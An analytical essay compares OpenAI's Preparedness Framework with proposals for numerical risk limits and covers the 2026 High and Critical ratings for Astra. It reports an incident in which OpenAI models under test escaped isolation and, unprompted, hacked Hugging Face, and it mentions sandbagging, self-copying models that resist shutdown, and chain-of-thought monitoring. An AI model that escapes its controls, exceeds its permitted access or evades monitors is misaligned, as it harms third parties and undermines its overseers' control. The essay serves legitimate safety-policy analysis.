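A risk model includes only the routes to harm that somebody thought of. If it leaves one out, the total is too low, and the calculation won't show the error. Campos and colleagues give the example of a risk model that might cover only what an AI system learned in training, and leave out the missing knowledge that a user can now supply by pasting long documents into the conversation. They want red-teamers to search for new routes without a fixed list. The clearest sign of a gap is an incident that fits none of the scenarios. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios are about misuse, so they all begin with a human attacker. A developer that had added up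 the risk from all nine would have left out the Hugging Face attack, which an AI model carried out during a test.

A risk model can also include the right route to harm but omit one of the ways AI affects it. The biology example assumes that AI changes a novice's chance of success but not the number of novices who try. If easier methods also doubled that number, the added risk would be 90 times the tolerance instead of 40, and the safeguard target would rise to 98.9%.

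A target of 97.5% is falsely precise, because the uplift estimate behind it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Small errors also multiply. If five factors are each too low by a factor of 1.5, their product is too low by a factor of more than seven. Developers can check whether such errors matter by varying each input within the range the experts consider plausible and seeing whether the decision changes. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line, which is one reason to prefer triggers based on capability. If the range includes the acceptable level of risk, the developer doesn't know whether the risk exceeds that level, and should say so.

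Breaking an attack into steps may not improve the estimate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* guessed that it would be better to show experts the model and ask them directly for the yearly risk. SaferAI could test this by having one panel estimate each step and another estimate the yearly risk directly. If the two panels' results for the yearly risk were far apart, at least one of the methods would be unreliable.

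Experts also drift towards numbers they have already seen. In the malware study, all the experts started from 25%, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty. In the study of nine attacks, the reviewers received a finished set of baseline figures, which may have made them less likely to propose very different ones. Researchers can check for this by keeping the first private estimates, as Murray and colleagues did, and by comparing the answers of separate panels. Agreement among the simulated experts is weak evidence because all five were the same AI model with different instructions.

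The most important failure for a company grading itself is choosing inputs to get the answer it wants. Suppose OpenAI had the model in the biology example, with safeguards that removed only 90% of the risk. It could assume that 25 novices try each year instead of 50, and that 1% of successes kill a thousand people instead of 2%. The estimated added risk would fall to ten times the tolerance, so removing 90% would be exactly enough. Neither change would look outrageous, because nobody knows the true figures.

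Outsiders could suspect this if several inputs moved in the same direction after the test results came in, or if estimates repeatedly fell just below the limit. They would need to see the earlier versions to notice. The schedule that Campos and colleagues recommend would help, because a developer that sets its inputs before the final training run doesn't yet know which values would keep its estimate below the limit.

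## The case for triggers based on capability

If a company can cut its estimated risk by three-quarters by halving two inputs that nobody can check, people have good reason to distrust such estimates. OpenAI relies instead on whether a model can do a particular thing, which it can observe. The Preparedness Framework came out eight months before SaferAI's study and isn't a reply to it, so the following account of OpenAI's reasons is reconstructed from the framework's text.

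### OpenAI's reasons

Under its framework, OpenAI makes an ability a Tracked Category only if it can find or build tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This policy keeps OpenAI from promising to act on things it can't test. But it also means that dangers that are hard to test for or model, such as an AI system that copies itself and resists shutdown, come under looser rules. A limit on risk could cover those dangers too, though the estimates for them would be very poor.

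OpenAI's thresholds describe concrete abilities, which testers can observe directly, unlike a 1 in 10,000 risk. For example, a tester can see whether a model finds the fault in a laboratory procedure, and testers who disagree about the result can run the test again. OpenAI's biological tests follow an attack through five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent.

OpenAI also has a threat model for each category of capability on its list, explaining how the capability could lead to severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group must approve each threat model. These provide a version of the link between capability and harm that SaferAI asks for, apparently in words instead of numbers. But the framework describes each harm in only a few sentences, so outsiders can't see why OpenAI decided that the danger begins at High and not somewhat below it.

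A capability test can sometimes make a risk estimate unnecessary. In the biology calculation, an uplift of zero makes the added risk zero, however many terrorists there are. OpenAI relied on this argument in April 2025, when it wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. But the argument works only below the threshold, because the other factors matter once a model can give real help. OpenAI has since rated GPT-5.3-Codex High and Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

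OpenAI lets the Safety Advisory Group's judgement override test scores. A fixed rule would force the group to act on a score even when it had good reason to think the score was wrong. However, this discretion also lets the group explain away accurate scores.

### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. The Forum's technical report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how its members write their safety frameworks. According to the report, these frameworks typically focus on a few severe and irreversible risks, and set clear thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or development until its safeguards are sufficient. Developers define the thresholds to keep the risks "within acceptable levels".

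The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from a few months earlier, uses the phrase "tolerable levels" instead. It describes a threshold as a sign that a model's potential risks warrant deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. It also says thresholds are hard to set because AI changes quickly and understanding of its risks is still at an early stage.

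If a threshold is mainly a prompt to look more closely, it needn't correspond to the most risk a company will accept. That is a fair answer to the complaint that High isn't a probability. But the Forum's wording implies that its members have some acceptable level of risk in mind and that thresholds can keep risk below it, and SaferAI wants to know what that level is.

### Why capability is easier to evaluate than risk

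Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, but they agree with the industry that such thresholds are difficult to use in practice. A company can test a model's abilities in-house, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how capable they are, and how well society has prepared. No single organisation has all of this information. The company knows what the model can do and how customers use it, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

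They compare three possible bases for a rule: the computing power used in training, capability, and risk. Computing power is the easiest to measure, and a developer can forecast it early. But it is a very poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look, as the EU's AI Act does at 10²⁵ operations. Capability is a better guide but harder to measure. Risk is what people care about, but it is the hardest to measure. For now, they would have companies act mainly on capability, because capability test results are "significantly less uncertain" than estimates of risk.

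A company can still accurately measure the wrong ability, such as one that turns out to be harmless. Koessler and colleagues also think developers mostly ask whether an ability could cause a catastrophe, not how likely it is to do so. This can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model, or society may have improved its defences. If OpenAI estimated the risk, it might therefore find that it could relax a threshold. SaferAI expects the opposite, and neither side can show it is right without the estimates.

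### Rare harms, adaptable attackers and wide estimates

OpenAI writes that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may require significant safeguards before any harm has occurred. Engineers who estimate the risk of a reactor accident can at least look up how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparable record for the steps of a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help.

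The lack of past cases is a problem for every risk estimate, including the one implicit in a capability threshold. When OpenAI decided that meaningful help for novices belongs at High, it judged that the danger becomes serious at about that point, and it had no more past cases to go on than SaferAI's experts do. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which would improve both risk thresholds and capability thresholds.

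Unlike floods, attackers respond to what defenders do. A criminal who can't get help from one model may try another, or wait until somebody publishes a new jailbreak, and an estimate based on last year's attempts may then be badly wrong. Capability tests are less vulnerable to this problem because OpenAI's testers don't have to predict what attackers will choose to do. They try to find the most that an attacker could get out of the model with the best tools available, which probably changes less suddenly than attackers' plans.

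That is an advantage when OpenAI rates a model. It helps much less when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough, because that depends on how attackers respond to them. Anyone who approves a release is predicting that response, even if they don't put a probability on it.

Risk estimates also vary widely. In SaferAI's ransomware study, human and simulated experts could differ by more than a factor of ten. Suppose a company's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and its experts put the risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The company can't decide what to do from that estimate because the range spans the limit, but it usually can from a test score that varies by only a few points between runs.

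A capability score is precise, but it doesn't measure risk, which is the quantity that matters. Two researchers can agree that a model scored 70% and still disagree by a factor of a hundred about what that means for the chance of an attack, and acting on the score does not resolve that disagreement.

A wide range can also be enough to show that a risk is too high. If the experts' range ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, all of it would lie above the limit. If a range straddles the limit, a company can decide beforehand whether to go by the upper end or the middle. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a choice between two kinds of error, since a company will hold back some safe models under a cautious rule and let through some dangerous ones under a lenient rule.

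### Manipulation and speed

Koessler and colleagues concede that a stated limit on risk gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, with "an added veneer of plausibility". A promise to minimise risk "sufficiently" creates less of this temptation, but only because the company can call the risk acceptable after estimating it, and so has no need to manipulate the estimate.

Companies can manipulate capability tests as well. Testers can stop early, pick easier questions, or leave out software tools that would have raised the score. OpenAI requires testers to use the strongest settings, which guards against some of this. But its own staff apply the rule, and the company promises outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

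Koessler and colleagues suggest outside checks on risk estimates and dividing the work of estimation among several assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor could estimate how much a model helps with acquiring the agent, another how much it helps with releasing it, and so on through the same five stages that OpenAI tests. An assessor who sees only one stage will find it harder to guess which answer would bring the total under the limit.

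OpenAI also needs a method that works quickly. In 2025 it wrote that it could release better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep pace. It therefore runs automated tests on every covered model and checks those tests with occasional slower studies. It also starts work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. By contrast, SaferAI's experts needed two rounds of estimates to cover one kind of ransomware attack. If OpenAI had to commission a similar study before every release, it would either delay the release or rush the estimate.

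However, nobody has to repeat the slow part each time. A dam's engineers work out once where to paint the mark, and revise it if conditions change, so the keeper only has to check whether the water has reached it.

### Objections to naming any number

Some objections would remain even if the estimates were good. One is that AI models resemble electricity, which has so many uses that no power company could foresee all the consequences or be responsible for them. Koessler and colleagues consider this a valid concern but point out that the law already deals with it, because causing harm isn't always enough to make someone liable. Regulators would likewise have to specify which effects count. They think a limit on developers is especially justified for single events that do large-scale harm, when there is no other company between the developer and the user that could be held responsible instead.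 A terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's help would be an example.

A company that sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk has to say how many deaths it would risk and at what probability. People disagree about how to value a life, how much weight to give future generations, and how cautious to be when they know little. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide to train or release a model, so they are already making these choices. SaferAI gives the same reason for wanting companies to put their risk tolerance in writing.

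Koessler and colleagues argue instead that if agreeing on a number will be slow and difficult, people should start discussing it soon so that they don't have to finish in a hurry.

### Setting thresholds by risk and acting on capability

They themselves recommend that a company first state how much risk it will accept, then use this limit, together with risk models, to help decide where to set its capability thresholds and which safeguards go with them. The company would then base most decisions on capability. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use their safety goals to judge whether plants need new general requirements.

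Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the limit to inform decisions without determining them. Suppose a company has a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a new model is below every capability threshold, but a new estimate puts its risk at 1 in 3,000. A strict rule would forbid the release, but Koessler and colleagues would allow a milder response. The company might have to notify its board or a regulator, possibly one with the power to veto the release, or run further tests with outside evaluators. The estimate would then serve as a check on misplaced or outdated thresholds.

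The table compares this position with OpenAI's and with the SaferAI procedure that Campos and colleagues describe.

| | OpenAI | Koessler and colleagues | Campos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated limit on risk | None with a probability | Yes | Yes |
| Basis for capability thresholds | Threat models and judgement | The limit and risk models, along with expert judgement and principles of safe design | A calculation from the limit and the available safeguards |
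| What triggers safeguards | Mainly the model's capability | Mainly the model's capability | The model's score on a risk indicator, usually a capability test |
| If safeguards can't bring the risk within the limit | No deployment, but OpenAI doesn't define the limit | A strong reason to stop or investigate, which decision-makers may override | A pause in development |

The third row shows that all three approaches let staff act on test results, so the need for speed and repeatable measurements doesn't favour OpenAI over its critics. OpenAI could keep its High and Critical thresholds, automated tests and Safety Advisory Group, but also state the maximum level of risk it accepts and explain how the thresholds relate to it.

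OpenAI would also gain from this. Nobody can currently tell whether High in biology carries about the same risk as High in cybersecurity, so the company could be spending heavily on the smaller danger. Koessler and colleagues note that risk estimates would reveal such a mismatch even without a limit. But a limit makes it harder for a company to ignore its estimates.

The two groups of critics still disagree about how strictly the limit should bind. Koessler and colleagues would let a company leave a threshold unchanged after finding that it doesn't keep risk within the limit, if the capabilities bring substantial benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. A determined company could nearly always find one of those reasons. Campos and colleagues would allow no exceptions, so companies would have to rely on estimates that can be wrong by a factor of ten.

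Their compromise is also least useful for the most important models. OpenAI uses a capability threshold to decide when to start worrying about a model. Astra has already reached Critical, the framework's highest level, so OpenAI now has to judge how much risk remains despite its safeguards. A limit on risk would have to guide that judgment directly, which is the use Koessler and colleagues trust least.

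### The November 2026 proposal

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman say the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people themselves become more capable. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman and Brockman also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

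They suggest comparing models by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that developers kept out of its training. OpenAI reports its logarithm, and lower scores are better. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%, and 0.8 means about 45%. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason productively in steps. Pachocki writes that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8.

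A limit on perplexity has one advantage over the High and Critical thresholds, which cover only the dangerous abilities that somebody thought to list. It could make developers stop before a model gains an ability that nobody had foreseen. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more new abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.7, and says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

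But perplexity is an even less direct measure of potential harm than a named ability is. Pachocki acknowledges that it wasn't at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. The measure also misses improvements that developers make after the first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of the progress between them.

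Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki himself lists this weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing companies that use different test texts. Microsoft avoided the second problem by testing one of its models on OpenAI's own test set, using the same method of dividing text into tokens, and reported a score of 0.819. In Koessler and colleagues' scheme, perplexity seems closest to computing power, which is useful for picking out models that need attention but a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe.

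Passing the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, but much of the rest is undecided. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date. He gives a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as an example of the progress he wants to see first, but Reuters found that he doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman's post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said that the details would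 matter a lot.

Shared limits would ease one problem with OpenAI's current framework. If every developer had to meet the same standard at the same threshold, OpenAI would have less reason to relax its safeguards under the marginal-risk clause.

The post doesn't state an acceptable level of risk, though. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, as A News reports. This sounds like zero tolerance for that risk. But nobody can show that the chance of losing control is zero, so a developer that took the statement literally could never build superintelligence, and any other developer would have to decide what chance is small enough. Altman also says society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. That would give the public a say, as Koessler and colleagues want,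 but over AI's level of intelligence rather than the probability of harm.

Proof of good monitoring, like a refusal rate, wouldn't be enough to put a number on the remaining risk, which would also depend on how often the models attempt something dangerous and how much harm follows.

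## Whether High and Critical leave enough margin before severe harm

A threshold has to trigger safeguards early enough for them to work, whether OpenAI sets it by perplexity or by a named ability. Critics have argued since the 2023 beta that High and Critical come too late. OpenAI later rewrote some of the definitions they objected to, so not all of their complaints apply to version 2.

### What the critics objected to

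In comments on the beta, SaferAI called the High and Critical thresholds "often substantially too high" and asked OpenAI to lower them for most risks. Its example was a model that could help an undergraduate make a biological weapon. The beta rated such a model High, which allowed OpenAI to keep training it. SaferAI found this unacceptable because, with the security of the time, someone might steal the model. It wanted no one to train a High model until security could stop even a state-backed thief with a budget of billions.

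Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the beta's Critical levels seemed too high, and that High and Critical were often close together. In cybersecurity, a model reached High if it could either find valuable exploits against hardened targets by itself or carry out a detailed attack plan it was given. He thought a model that could do both would be almost at Critical.

Mowshowitz also imagined a model just short of High that lets many people carry out serious attacks that were previously beyond them, but only if they keep helping it. OpenAI could have released this model under the beta, and he didn't think releasing it would obviously be responsible. Still, he thought the cyber levels were better than most of the others.

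Zach Stein-Perlman raised a similar problem with version 2 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He pointed out that High in cybersecurity requires a model to automate attacks or the discovery of flaws, and that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates anything. He thought Critical sounded extremely high. But he didn't find models below High in AI self-improvement frightening.

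| Complaint | Where it stands under version 2 |
|---|---|
| Biology: OpenAI may train a model that can help an undergraduate make a weapon | Still applies in part. OpenAI may train such a model, but now lists the security controls it requires |
| Biology: High and Critical are hard to tell apart | Mostly resolved. OpenAI removed the overlapping clauses, and Mowshowitz welcomed the new wording |
| Cybersecurity: Critical requires exploits in all software | Mostly resolved. "All" became "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
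| Cybersecurity: a model can greatly help human attackers without reaching High | Still applies |
| AI self-improvement: Critical comes too late | Applies more strongly, because OpenAI raised the level |
| A halt at Critical comes after the dangerous model already exists | Still applies in part. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for models it forecasts will reach Critical |

The security controls in the first row are hard to assess. Stein-Perlman found they were mostly general principles, such as multi-factor authentication, which don't show how difficult it would be to steal a model.

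The complaint about AI self-improvement is the easiest to verify. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical is the fivefold speed-up in research, which has to last "several months". If "several" means three, OpenAI's models will have advanced about three generations before the company can confirm that they crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz made this calculation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and expected at least four generations, since each new model would speed up research further. This test therefore provides no margin. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, and its other test, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier warning.

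### What a margin has to cover

A safety margin is the distance between the point that triggers safeguards and the point at which harm becomes likely. Suppose a dam's keeper reads the water level once a day and may misread it by 10 centimetres. In a storm, the water can rise 20 centimetres between readings and another 40 while the gates open. The mark at which he opens the gates then has to be at least 70 centimetres below the top of the wall.

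For an AI model, the measurement error is the gap between what testers get it to do and what it can really do. OpenAI treats a one-off test result as a lower bound and says it allows for this uncertainty, but doesn't give the size of the allowance. Stein-Perlman objected that the whole point of testing is to find an upper bound. He suggested adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of how much better the model would do with better methods. If a score of 70% indicates danger and later improvements might add ten points, the company should act at 60%.

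OpenAI plans to use a conservative upper bound in one case, when a model may be deliberately underperforming and testers can't overcome it, but such a bound is needed in other cases too. SaferAI thought that within a year of a model's release, people would probably have better ways of enhancing it than any the evaluators had tried. It suggested repeating the tests, perhaps every three months. It also warned about models that fall slightly below the threshold in every category. Such a model would trigger no safeguards, though its combined abilities might make it more dangerous than a model slightly above one threshold.

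The margin must also cover how far a model can advance between tests. In the beta, OpenAI planned to test models at every doubling of effective computing power during training. SaferAI praised this because at least one important ability had emerged fully over a fivefold increase, so a developer testing less often could largely miss its emergence. In version 2, OpenAI commits to testing models before deployment. It also tests at a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. How far a model can advance unobserved therefore depends partly on the accuracy of those forecasts.

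Safeguards also take time to build, and OpenAI promises to halt development only when a model reaches the Critical threshold. Mowshowitz argued that by then the company has already made a model that could be stolen or do something dangerous during training. He wanted development to stop whenever further training might plausibly take a model past that threshold.

### Seven months from High to Critical

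Cybersecurity is the first area in which OpenAI's models have reached both levels, so it gives some idea of how much time passes between High and Critical. In April 2025, OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini, the first models it launched under version 2, to be below High in every category. It gave its first High rating in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. About seven months later, on 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical.

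OpenAI had less warning about Astra itself. On 7 August, it wrote that it had concluded the night before, based on evaluations from the past few days, that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities. The formal designation followed 25 days later.

Whether seven months is enough depends on how long the safeguards for Critical take to build. As an invented example, suppose that OpenAI starts building them when a model reaches High, that its tests lag two months behind what skilled users can do with a model, and that it tests once a month. A model could have reached Critical up to three months before OpenAI finds out, which leaves four of the seven months to build the safeguards. If they take six months, OpenAI would have to start two months before any model reaches High.

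OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack gives some evidence of how long such work takes. The company linked its own models to the attack on 20 July. On 26 August, more than five weeks later, it reported that some research was slowly resuming under new controls and that other work still needed further security upgrades. The upgrades were unfinished even though they were urgent and had the company's full attention.

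The seven months are only one interval, measured between announcements rather than between the dates when models gained the abilities. Progress may be slower in other categories. OpenAI began applying High in biology in 2025, and the first model it designated as Critical in any category was Astra, more than eight months after the end of that year. The interval is also weak evidence about the margin at High. By OpenAI's definition, a High model already significantly increases the risk of severe harm, so its safeguards have to be ready when it is released.

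### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking ability escaped the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. The models obtained limited private data and credentials for some of Hugging Face's internal systems. An investigation by the research institute METR found that about 700 agents (copies of the models working separately) directly attacked the company over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

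OpenAI hadn't yet designated any model as Critical. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company had rated earlier systems High and that Astra wasn't involved in the attack.

If the research model was below Critical, a model can attack an outside company on its own before reaching the level at which OpenAI promises to halt development. If it was already at Critical, OpenAI was late to recognise it. The attack partly fits the description of Critical, since the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws without human direction. But Critical also requires such exploits in many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets, and it isn't clear that this attack qualifies.

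The attack doesn't prove that the levels are close to catastrophe, because a break-in at one company is very far from severe harm as OpenAI defines it. The models were also running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. It also says that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran both checks itself and in hindsight, but they suggest that safeguards it already had could have controlled the models.

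A lower High threshold wouldn't have helped if OpenAI had still left those safeguards off during testing. Under version 2, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI might not count a test as deployment. The attack is therefore better evidence that a High rating requires too few safeguards inside the company than that the High threshold is set at the wrong level. A lower Critical threshold could have made more difference, because a Critical rating requires safeguards during development.

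A margin also helps only if someone acts on the warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw agents gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the agents' activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Stein-Perlman had taken some comfort in thinking that people would probably notice small-scale misuse of a released model before anything worse happened. The same reasoning could apply to accidents during testing, but only if the people who notice a problem can get the test stopped.

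### A trial with 153 novices

The evidence from biology is more favourable to OpenAI. In 2025 it applied High there as a precaution, without waiting for proof that a model had reached the level. A laboratory trial that summer suggests this left some margin. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

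Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If a capability threshold is supposed to come before the danger, this is roughly the result one would hope for, because safeguards were in place while the models still gave novices little practical help.

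But Hong and colleagues didn't rule out that the models helped. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people less successful, to 2.62.

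The trial was also too small to reliably detect a difference in such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, almost three times the actual share. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other limits affect how far the result applies to a real attack:

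- The tasks were separate and in some cases simplified, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. A real attacker would face more obstacles, though AI might help with those too.
- Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A more skilled user might have got more help.
- The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

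The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI co-founded, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, so the funding is less likely to have influenced the result.

The trial also has little bearing on the wording of High. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI doesn't say whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them. Without that figure, nobody can say what result would have put the models over the threshold. The margin in 2025 came from OpenAI's decision to act early, and the company could wait longer next time without changing the definition.

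### Judging a level without a tolerance

In its comments on the beta, SaferAI accepted that mapping capabilities to risks would be the best way to settle disagreements about the levels. Mowshowitz wrote that he was happy to "talk price" with OpenAI, but that the two of them were often far apart. Neither had stated what probability of severe harm they would accept. Critics who call a level too high are therefore applying their own tolerance for risk, usually without stating it.

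Some faults in the thresholds are visible even without a stated acceptable level of risk. A test that needs several months of data can't give early warning. A developer can also compare how long safeguards take to build with how quickly its models move from one level to the next. If the safeguards take longer and the developer doesn't pause, it will have a model without the safeguards that model needs. These are faults by OpenAI's own standards, because OpenAI decided that a model at that level needs the safeguards.

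Most of the dispute is about how much help a model may give before it needs safeguards, and the trial shows why that can't be settled without a number for acceptable risk. For the three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. In the invented biology example, 50 novices a year each have a 0.1% chance of success without AI, and 2% of successes kill at least a thousand people. If the same ratio applied there, which is a big leap from harmless laboratory tasks, a model without safeguards would add about 1 in 3,100 to the yearly risk of an event that deadly, or about 1 in 740 at the top of the range.

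Someone who accepts an annual risk of at most 1 in 10,000 would conclude that even the models of mid-2025 needed safeguards, and that the High threshold is set too high if it excludes them. Someone who accepts 1 in 1,000 would be satisfied with the central estimate and worry only about the top of the range. Someone who accepts 1 in 500 might think that OpenAI applied High too early, and that its restrictions hindered legitimate biologists for too little benefit. All three could agree on every result of the trial, but none could show that OpenAI had set High in the wrong place by its own standard, because OpenAI hasn't said how much risk it would accept.

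## How OpenAI has judged remaining risk acceptable at High and Critical

OpenAI has decided several times whether a dangerous model's remaining risk was acceptable. It released ChatGPT agent at High in biology, GPT-5.3-Codex at High in cybersecurity and GPT-6 Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, and held back Astra's successor. If the company applies a consistent standard, a reader of the Preparedness Framework should have been able to predict at least some of these decisions.

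### Two releases at High

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. At that rating, the framework requires security controls and safeguards against misuse, and by launching the agent, OpenAI judged them sufficient.

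OpenAI deserves credit for the cautious rating, since waiting for proof could have meant releasing the agent without those safeguards. But the decision is a poor precedent for models confirmed to be High, because safeguards that are good enough when High capability is only suspected may be too weak once it is confirmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff see a one in four chance that a model has reached High, and that a model at High would add 1 in 5,000 to the yearly risk of a severe attack even with safeguards. The expected addition is then 1 in 20,000. If tests confirm the rating, it rises to 1 in 5,000 with the same safeguards.

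In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though new models could reach the High level, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*. Two months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI writes that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then. These safeguards are refusals trained into the model, automatic classifiers that look for abuse, and later checks to find and disrupt attackers.

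It was harder to tell which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments with that launch. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of models at High in cybersecurity. But it says the danger of a model bypassing its controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The requirement could therefore apply to every model at High in cybersecurity, or only to those that also have this autonomy. People could disagree about which safeguards OpenAI owed even before considering whether those safeguards worked well enough.

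### Astra and the promise to halt development

The framework called for a halt at Critical until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Anyone relying on this in July 2026 would have predicted that OpenAI would first update the framework, then stop completely if the safeguards weren't ready, and only then release the model.

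| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | How it fits the April 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements | The rule applies once a model reaches Critical. But OpenAI had given treating a model as over a threshold in such cases as its example of a safety margin |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's, and kept its largest run on hold | A partial halt, which OpenAI attributed to the Hugging Face attack |
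| 28 August | Restarted the large run, meant for future versions of Astra | Allowed if OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards by then |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical, described its safeguards and judged them sufficient for release | Apparently the first public account of what safeguards at Critical must achieve |
| 3 September | Released Astra | Allowed, given the judgement two days earlier |

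OpenAI's August measures included isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that checks every token a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, and that OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release.

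OpenAI took these steps before it was sure of the rating, but it never halted development completely. It paused the Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. After the two-week pause in training, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Then it restarted the large run four days before it rated Astra Critical.

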